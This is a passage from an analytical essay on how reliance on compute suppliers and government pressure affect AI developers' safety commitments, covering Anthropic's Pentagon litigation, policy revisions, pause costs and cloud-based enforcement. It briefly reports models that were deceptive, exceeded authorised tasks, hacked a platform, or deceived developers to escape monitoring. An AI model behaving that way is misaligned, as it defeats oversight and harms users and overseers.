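Most of the client states that gave way faced a patron that put its demand ahead of everything else it wanted from them. The US government also wanted other things from Anthropic. Hegseth's order required Anthropic to keep supplying the military for up to six months. In April Anthropic began offering a new model, Mythos, for defence against cyberattacks, and within two weeks Amodei was discussing it with senior White House officials. The National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly started using it. Pakistan was in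 a similar position in the 1980s, when the United States objected to its nuclear programme but needed its help in Afghanistan.

Anthropic may also have had little to gain by giving in. In the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of its contract. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the department's terms on 27 February wouldn't have spared the company. A threat works badly if the client expects punishment either way. But Amodei couldn't have known in February that government lawyers would argue this, and Hegseth had told him that agreeing would end the matter.

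Refusing also brought some commercial benefits. According to Reuters, Claude became the most-downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion to $19 billion within a few weeks, though much of that growth probably had other causes. Anthropic told the court that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate covered lost customers, and losing its compute would have cost much more.

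Anthropic could also ask an American judge to stop the American defence secretary, and it got an injunction within a month, whereas Taiwan could only complain to the government that was pressing it. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, which made its refusal easier to defend. Both facts make the case weaker evidence of how Anthropic would respond to pressure from Amazon. A cloud company that delayed an expansion for its own reasons would probably be within its rights, and no court would order it to speed up.

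### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth had used two laws, and Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the federal appeals court in Washington. That court's ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), came a month after Lin's and went the other way:

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
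| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose sabotage or manipulation counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, because it had openly insisted on contract terms | Yes, because Claude might not perform as the military needed |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
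| Result | Designation and contractor ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" partly explains the disagreement, since an American company with a contract dispute fits much more easily under the second. But the judges also read similar facts differently. The D.C. Circuit relied on occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin discussed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem.

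The D.C. Circuit and Lin also gave different accounts of Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The D.C. Circuit said a dispute over whether the contract allowed that use had left the department unsure that it could rely on the model. In Lin's account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

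Lin seems to have the stronger argument about sabotage. The government first claimed that Anthropic could shut Claude down during an operation, then stopped relying on that claim and said it was worried about future updates. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeal hearing in May. That description fits both Claude and OpenAI's models.

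The department has a stronger argument about reliability. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". A military can reasonably refuse to buy a product on those terms. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but objected to the punishment that went beyond this.

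The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges interfering in military procurement during a war. The September ruling was two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", as Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.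 The case was still open in late November.

The wider ban matters most for Anthropic's compute, and it was at issue in the California case, where the government didn't defend it. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower exclusion, so its ruling doesn't stop Amazon or Google from renting chips to Anthropic. The ruling could still affect them indirectly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a trade body that supported Anthropic, argues that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. A company that sells to the military might build less on Claude as a result, even without being told to.

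### SpaceX and the right to cancel

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in a post that the company could reclaim its compute if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. This would work very differently from SpaceX's right under its contract with Anthropic to cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The condition in Musk's post concerns safety, so if he meant it, the threat gives Anthropic a reason to be more careful, not less. But "harmed humanity" could mean almost anything, and Musk would be judging a competitor of his own Grok models. Unless the contract contains a similar condition, the post gives SpaceX no additional right to take the data centre back.

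The cancellation right is the more serious source of leverage because SpaceX wouldn't have to show any harm. It could cancel because it wanted the chips for Grok, another customer offered more, or Musk disliked something Anthropic had done. SpaceX is Anthropic's largest supplier by yearly cost, and 90 days would give Anthropic little time to replace that much capacity. However, Anthropic has the same right, and SpaceX relies so heavily on Anthropic's payments that it would want another tenant ready before giving notice.

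Anthropic therefore depends on SpaceX a good deal, and will be more exposed to it in 2027. But Musk's post didn't ask Anthropic to weaken any safety commitment, and there is no sign that Anthropic weakened one to please him, so this case supports no verdict either way. A demand from SpaceX in 2027 to loosen a safety rule, backed by the threat of cancellation, would be a much better test.

### Amazon and the June restrictions

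In June 2026 The Information reported that Jassy had raised concerns about an Anthropic model before the government imposed restrictions. If so, Amazon was more active than in the Pentagon dispute, when Jassy reportedly declined to take a side. But the order of events doesn't show that his concerns led to the restrictions. The government was also controlling access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that month, so it may not have needed prompting from Amazon.

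Whether this is evidence of erosion depends on what Jassy wanted and whom he told. If he thought the model was dangerous, Amazon was asking for more caution than Anthropic had shown. If he was worried about Amazon's own products, he might have been using safety as an argument against a competitor. Either way, he would not have been asking Anthropic to drop a safety commitment.

A supplier could still have a great deal of power over a developer by complaining to the government, because officials can restrict a model without the developer's agreement. That would be a form of bypassing, though here it would have led to tighter limits. The report isn't enough to establish that this happened, so this case gets no verdict either.

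### Nvidia and chip exports

Anthropic's disagreement with Nvidia has been much more public. In April 2025 Anthropic argued for stricter American limits on exports of advanced chips, partly to keep them from China. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China, accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales".

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to use more of Nvidia's chips. Two months later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, which suggests that the investment had not made Anthropic quieter about chip exports.

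In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hinted that the company might stop investing in Anthropic, according to a Reuters headline. But the headline also mentioned OpenAI, so he was unlikely to be punishing Anthropic for its views on exports.

The case is mildly encouraging, because Anthropic kept criticising a supplier's business after accepting its money. It doesn't count as a refusal under the test, though, because Anthropic's view on exports is a position on government policy rather than a safety commitment, which is a promise about its own models. Nvidia argued back in public, but there is no evidence that it threatened to withhold chips. Anthropic also had less to fear from Nvidia than many developers do, since it runs much of its work on chips designed by Google and Amazon.

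## Safety commitments that changed or held without a supplier's demand

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, suppliers rarely asked for a weaker safety commitment. But the need to pay bills can change a policy without anyone asking for the change, as it did in Egypt in the 1870s. A developer that owes its suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year may drop a promise because keeping it would mean losing too many sales. If that is happening, commitments should weaken as the bills grow, recover when money is plentiful, and weaken less at companies that own their chips.

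### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used if-then rules. If a model could, for example, help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to pause unless it had stricter safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarized this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

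Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
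| When Anthropic must hold back | Whenever its safeguards are inadequate | Only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures |
| Stronger safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own requirements | Mostly recommendations for the industry |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic need not adopt the stronger ones |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the industry |
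| Explaining the overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

The old promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause, which Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research group GovAI. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened it so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

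Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't match them. Karnofsky admits that people could easily think the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast".

The change still counts as erosion. Under the old text, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a careless rival, whereas now it can carry on unless it is clearly ahead or its rivals are all careful. It kept all its existing safeguards but weakened its promise about more powerful models.

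### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. The US government had also done little about AI safety. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to implement some of the later safeguards. The research institute RAND describes the highest security level it defines, which is meant to stop the most capable national cyber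 agencies, as "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund agree that careless rivals are a real problem, but they argue that a pause would have convinced people that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Reporting that the risk is unacceptable and releasing the model anyway, they say, won't have the same effect. They add that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and that if regulation is the answer, Anthropic should have lobbied harder for it.

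They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its rivals, such as a minimum budget for safety work or board approval for its most capable models. This is the hardest objection to answer, because such promises would have been a small burden whatever anyone else did.

On balance, Williams and Freund prefer the new policy to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

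Anthropic didn't mention the cost of compute among these reasons, but its main argument partly depends on it. Safety research on the most powerful models takes a lot of compute, and Anthropic needs sales or investors to pay for it. With free chips, it could stop building stronger models and continue much of its research, though it would have less influence over its rivals. The cost of compute is therefore probably part of why a pause looked unattractive.

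### Whether the bills caused the change

The timing doesn't suggest that rising costs forced Anthropic to drop the promise. In the first half of 2025, according to Zinner, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55 percent of its revenue on them. Anthropic therefore kept the promise when its finances were weaker and dropped it as they improved. Google offered financing linked to revenue in March 2026, and Amazon's latest financing agreement followed in April. Both came after the new policy, although the negotiations may have started before it.

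The Pentagon dispute doesn't explain the change either. The policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* dates one of the accompanying goals to 19 February, before the ultimatum.

Falling costs relative to revenue aren't decisive, though, because the promise was also easier to keep in 2025, when Anthropic's models were further from the levels that might have required a pause.

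Better evidence comes from other developers. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

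These conditions are stricter than a right to copy any careless rival, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them. Suppose three developers have such a clause and a fourth releases a model with poor safeguards. One of the three could lower its safeguards to slightly above the fourth's, and the other two could then cite two careless rivals. All three could stay a little more protective than the fourth developer, yet the industry's standards would fall almost to the fourth's level.

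Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, writing that its adoption of the framework's safety protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Google designs its own AI chips and owns huge data centres, so it can't have been trying to please a compute supplier.

Three developers with different sources of compute thus made their safety policies depend on their rivals' policies. That makes competition a sufficient explanation for Anthropic's change. Anthropic depended on its suppliers in February 2026, and the text of its commitment weakened, but there is no sign that any supplier wanted or asked for the change. The verdict is that both this commitment and OpenAI's clause changed for another reason, mainly competition. The need to pay for compute may have contributed in both cases, but the evidence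 doesn't show how much.

### Four revisions by July

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. The first revision made clear that Anthropic could still pause when the policy didn't require it. Anthropic says in its change log that this had always been true. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This is better than saying nothing, but Anthropic could strongly consider a pause and decide against it without breaking the commitment.

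Other revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April Anthropic gave its independent trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising to show completely unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

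The changes to the danger thresholds may matter more, because they help determine when the remaining promises to delay apply. In February, the threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. By July, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

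Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and use it three times as efficiently, the overall gain is ninefold. Two years of progress in one would then be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The threshold also isn't met if AI's help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere.

This second route looks harder to meet than the February threshold, although the first route is new. A company under pressure to keep selling might well raise the threshold this way, but so might one trying in good faith to define something that is hard to define.

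Anthropic has met at least one of the goals it set itself in February, finishing an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards almost three months early. In October it also planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### What a three-month pause would cost

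Withdrawing a model from sale puts more immediate financial pressure on Anthropic than pausing training does. Anthropic loses revenue as soon as it withdraws a model, but it can keep selling its existing models during a pause.

The quarterly revenue and compute figures are averages, calculated by halving the first-half totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The table assumes the compute bill wouldn't fall, since the minimum payments would continue.

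| Three months at first-half 2026 rates | Normal | Training paused | All models withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $8.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Left for everything else | $3.7 billion | $3.7 billion | −$4.5 billion |

A training pause would cost Anthropic almost nothing at first, because it could use the spare chips to serve customers or do safety research. It was so short of compute in the third quarter that it bought about $5 billion of extra capacity, so a pause then might have saved money for a while.

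A pause would cost Anthropic sales later, if customers moved to a rival's newer model. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, which Mowshowitz puts at 45 percent above the second quarter's. If a pause prevented another 45 percent rise, Anthropic would lose about $7.6 billion in sales the next quarter. That assumption is extreme because much of the growth would probably come from models already on sale.

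The bills are also growing. At the end of September, Anthropic had about $70 billion of commitments due within a year, or $17.5 billion a quarter on average. Its revenue would not cover those commitments if it stayed at $16.8 billion a quarter, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet them. This is the best evidence that compute bills could weaken a safety commitment without any supplier asking for it.

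But Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its other costs in the third quarter were about $7.5 billion, judging by its revenue, compute bill and operating loss. With flat revenue and $17.5 billion of commitments, it would lose about $8.2 billion a quarter, and its savings would last roughly four years, or less if its commitments rose again, as they probably will. A three-month training pause would be expensive but wouldn't threaten the company.

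Withdrawing every model for three months would be much worse. At third-quarter rates, Anthropic would lose $16.8 billion in revenue and still owe $9.9 billion for compute. It would more likely withdraw only its newest model. Suppose that model brought in 40 percent of revenue, and customers who provided three quarters of that share switched to an older Claude model at similar prices. Anthropic would then lose 10 percent of its revenue, or about $1.7 billion in the quarter. The 40 percent and three-quarters figures are guesses, and the loss would be far larger if most of those customers went to OpenAI.

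A withdrawal could also cost Anthropic some of the money Google has promised, which depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses a target. A training pause would affect the twelve-month total only gradually, but a withdrawal would reduce it immediately, and the lost sales would keep it lower for a year. The effect would be large because the third quarter alone brought in about half the revenue of the first nine months of 2026.

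This condition rewards growth, but it doesn't give Google a say over safety. Anthropic would also miss the target if it made a bad model. Anthropic says it has always exceeded its targets. By the end of June it hadn't drawn any of the money, and it has enough cash to manage without it.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) asks whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Ordinary shareholders couldn't easily overrule such a pause, because Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to its October prospectus. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose.

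The directors can therefore accept a loss for the sake of safety, but they don't have to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the key passage from Amodei's essay about the delay.

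Some news reports described a broader pause than Amodei's passage, which mentions only pretraining. Eadicicco (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) that other research and development continued, and Rojas (2026) wrote in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the models already on sale remained available.

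Anthropic's delay in releasing its next model is evidence against the idea that compute bills prevent developers from being cautious. The company's compute commitments had never been larger, and Amodei said no safety incident had forced the delay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to safety and security work.

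But Anthropic could easily afford the delay. Its public offering earlier that month had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), though some of that went to shareholders who sold their own stock. A company with less money might not have delayed training.

However, the decision may have come before the offering. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new model. If this was the same delay, Anthropic told investors about it before asking them for money.

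Investors don't seem to have minded. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, although other news may have contributed.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much difference the delay made. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining other models and planned to use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably expose a claim this public if it were false.

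The delay was also short by Anthropic's past standards. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. At that time, Anthropic had no product on sale, much smaller bills and fewer close rivals. Amodei now calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

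Amodei also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. The difference roughly indicates how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept while its rivals carry on.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for slowing down, not stopping, and says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue for its mission. The November delay fits that claim, but Anthropic wasn't keeping a promise, since the policy no longer contained a general promise to pause. Nolan reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more convincing evidence, because the cost of delay rises as rivals release newer models.

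### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI had stronger financial reasons to hurry. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the *Financial Times*. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. By November 2026 it had also signed about $730 billion in compute contracts.

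In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Reuters quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

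OpenAI's decision not to release this model is evidence that compute bills don't reliably override safety standards. But the decision was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so withholding it was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI had another reason to be careful after its models hacked Hugging Face that summer.

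The case therefore shows that a heavily committed developer can delay a new model for safety reasons. The case would be stronger evidence if the model had been safe for paying customers but dangerous to everyone else. It also doesn't count as a refusal under the test, because there is no sign that a supplier pressed OpenAI to release the model.

### Developers that own their chips

If the need to rent compute weakens safety, developers that own their chips should do better. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Eight outside experts graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

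| Developer | Main source of compute | Grade | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Rented | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | Rented | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | Owned | C | 2.08 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Mostly owned | D | 1.17 |
| Meta | Mostly owned | D | 1.10 |

The two renters averaged 2.49 and the three owners 1.45, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The grades are a year old, so they don't reflect Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 or anything since.

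The scores don't show that renting is harmless, because the renters might have scored higher than the owners wherever they got their chips. Developers didn't become renters or owners by chance. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a safety mission, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company focused on safety. Neither had data centres, so both had to rent. Google and Meta were already rich and had their own data centres when they began to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

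Suppose starting a company with a safety mission adds 1.5 points to its score, and renting compute subtracts 0.5. The renters would score one point higher, almost exactly the difference in the table, even though renting had made them less safe.

Scores also vary almost as much among the owners as between the two groups. Google scored nearly a full point more than Meta, so something other than ownership affects the scores. Because the index relies heavily on published policies and company disclosures, it could easily miss a developer that quietly shortened its testing to please a supplier.

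Anthropic may eventually provide a better comparison, because it has begun to set up its own data centres. If it came to own most of its compute, we could compare its safety record before and after, with many of the same people in charge. Even then, a stronger commitment might have other causes, such as new laws or less competition.

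## Where the comparison with states fails

The AI cases so far include almost no open demands from suppliers to weaken a safety commitment, so any estimate of how a developer would respond has to come mainly from client states, which gave way to roughly a third of such demands on important matters. But companies differ from states in ways that could make erosion more or less likely than that:

| How AI developers and suppliers differ from states | Erosion, compared with the state record |
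| --- | --- |
| Suppliers may not want a weaker safety policy | Much less likely |
| Courts enforce supply contracts | Less likely while the contract lasts |
| A developer can use several suppliers at once | Less likely |
| A supplier may own part of its client and sell a rival model | Could go either way |
| A company can be bought or lose its staff | More likely |
| The models sit on the supplier's machines | More likely, mainly through bypassing |
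| A government stands above both parties | Depends on the government |
| A board can rewrite a safety commitment | More likely, but easier to reverse |

### What suppliers want

The most important difference is that patron states usually pressed a client because they wanted a particular policy, such as when the United States wanted South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French nuclear reprocessing plant. A compute supplier may not care how long a developer tests its models, and the supplier's own interests can conflict.

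If Anthropic delayed a new model by three months, a compute supplier would have a clear reason to object only if it also resold Claude. Amazon does, and it would lose some sales. As a seller of compute, it would lose little, because the minimum payments would continue. As a shareholder, it could lose or gain, since Anthropic's shares rose after the delay it announced in November. Google and SpaceX also sell rival models, so they would gain three months to catch up.

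Suppliers may even want stronger safety commitments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own business customers. If it leaked data or damaged a system, those customers would complain to the supplier, and some might sue. A supplier would also be embarrassed if someone used a model running in its data centres for a serious attack.

If a compute supplier wanted more caution, a developer's dependence on it could strengthen the developer's safety commitments. The nuclear cases fit this possibility better than they fit the claim that dependence weakens commitments, because the United States was pressing its clients to give up a dangerous technology, and South Korea's dependence made it more cautious than it wanted to be.

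SpaceX is the only supplier known to have publicly tied compute to a developer's safety. Elon Musk explained the lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic in May 2026, in posts quoted by Willison, a software developer and blogger. Musk wrote that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and "was impressed". He said SpaceX would supply companies that were "taking the right steps", and could take the compute back if their AI harmed humanity.

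Safety was probably not the main reason for the deal. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that analysts saw the deal as a way to win over investors before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Grok was not using all of the data centre, and Anthropic badly needed more chips. Later that month, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, Musk gave a different reason for reclaiming the chips, saying SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight".

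A supplier is therefore more likely to make demands about price or capacity than about safety. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya's argument that if data centres become scarcer, SpaceX could cancel its agreement with Anthropic and offer a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that SpaceX also faces a risk, because it would earn less if compute became cheap.

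Once SpaceX is supplying the full amount of compute, Anthropic will owe it about $3.1 billion a month. If SpaceX doubled the price, the monthly bill would be about $6.2 billion, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic might refuse, but if it paid, it would be under much more pressure to release models quickly, which could weaken a safety commitment even if SpaceX had no opinion about that commitment.

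Cloud companies also have a commercial reason not to interfere in their customers' policies. Tan and Thelen (2025), in *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition*, argue that these companies depend on long relationships with large business customers and cooperate with those customers more than they dominate them. If Amazon cut off Anthropic over a safety policy, Amazon's other customers might wonder whether they could rely on it.

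Suppose a supplier has a one in ten chance of ever demanding a weaker safety commitment, and the developer has a one in three chance of giving way if it does, as the state record suggests. The chance that open pressure weakens the commitment is then about 3 percent. The one in ten is a guess, but even a much higher figure would leave the overall chance well below one in three.

A supplier's indifference offers less protection against anticipatory compliance, where a developer acts on what it thinks the supplier wants, because the developer could guess wrongly. Finnish politicians, for example, kept a party out of government although Moscow may not have clearly wanted that. An indifferent supplier also has no motive to object when a developer drops a promise for some other reason.

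### Suppliers as enforcers

Governments could also require suppliers to care about safety. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that compute providers help to enforce AI rules, much as banks help to enforce laws against money laundering. They would have four jobs:

- **Security:** protecting models and data from theft.
- **Record keeping:** recording who uses large amounts of compute, and how much.
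- **Verification:** checking customers' identities and whether their computing matches what they have reported.
- **Enforcement:** limiting or cutting off compute for customers that break the rules.

Suppliers already have much of the information they would need. They know from billing how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Training a leading model looks different from serving customers because it keeps tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate for weeks, with little traffic to the outside internet. Researchers have trained software to tell types of AI work apart with 95 percent accuracy. But Heim and colleagues warn that this may not be accurate enough when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and that a customer could disguise its work.

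A supplier could probably tell whether a developer had kept a promise to pause a large training run, but it would have much more trouble checking a promise to test a model properly or to refuse certain uses of it. Suppliers can't normally see which data a developer uses or whether it has run a particular safety test. To find out, they would need access to the developer's code and data, or new techniques that let the developer prove such facts without revealing anything else.

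Little of the proposal has become law in the United States. It built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under that order, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in March 2025 in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

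Later American measures mostly concern foreign access to chips, and none of those below would have Amazon check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, describes January 2025 guidance on warning signs for cloud companies to look for when they train a model for a foreign-owned customer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that in May 2025 the government said it would not enforce some of the requirements introduced by the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which covered chip exports. The House of Representatives has since voted 369 to 22 for a bill on renting chips remotely, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another bill, introduced in June, that would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

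California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that neither state's law specifies what the receiving office should do with a report. Suppliers can't enforce a regulator's decision if the regulator has no clear power to make one.

Critics have also raised practical objections:

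- *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether cloud companies could legally and profitably monitor customers on the scale required.
- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one supplier could split its work among several others.
- *Beyond Training* (2026) cites the view that powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, make control through a few cloud companies partly obsolete.

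The last two objections are weaker for the largest developers. Few suppliers could replace the compute that Anthropic or OpenAI uses, and a developer would find it hard to hide a training run of that size from all of them.

A more basic objection is that the proposal gives private companies a regulator's power. Willison makes this point about Musk, who would presumably decide for himself what counts as harming humanity. A regulator usually has to apply published rules and give reasons, and the company it regulates can appeal, but SpaceX could simply use its right to cancel.

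Heim and colleagues partly answer this objection by calling for formal rules on who can have compute, clear roles for government and industry, and a process for appeals. The supplier would then mostly be carrying out a public decision. But they also suggest that suppliers could put safety requirements in their own terms of service and enforce them without waiting for government. The objection is much stronger against this second proposal, since a supplier could write safety terms that also hurt its competitors.

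Suppliers may also be too lenient. An airline loses one fare when it refuses a passenger, but Microsoft would put more than a third of its order backlog at risk if it cut off OpenAI. Heim and colleagues warn that close partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommend outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Google has a reason to be too harsh with Anthropic, because the two compete, and a reason to be too lenient, because Google owns part of Anthropic.

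Giving suppliers this role could therefore strengthen some safety commitments, especially promises to delay training. But it would also give suppliers another reason to threaten to withhold compute, and developers might struggle to tell whether a threat was motivated by safety or commercial interests.

### Contracts and alternative suppliers

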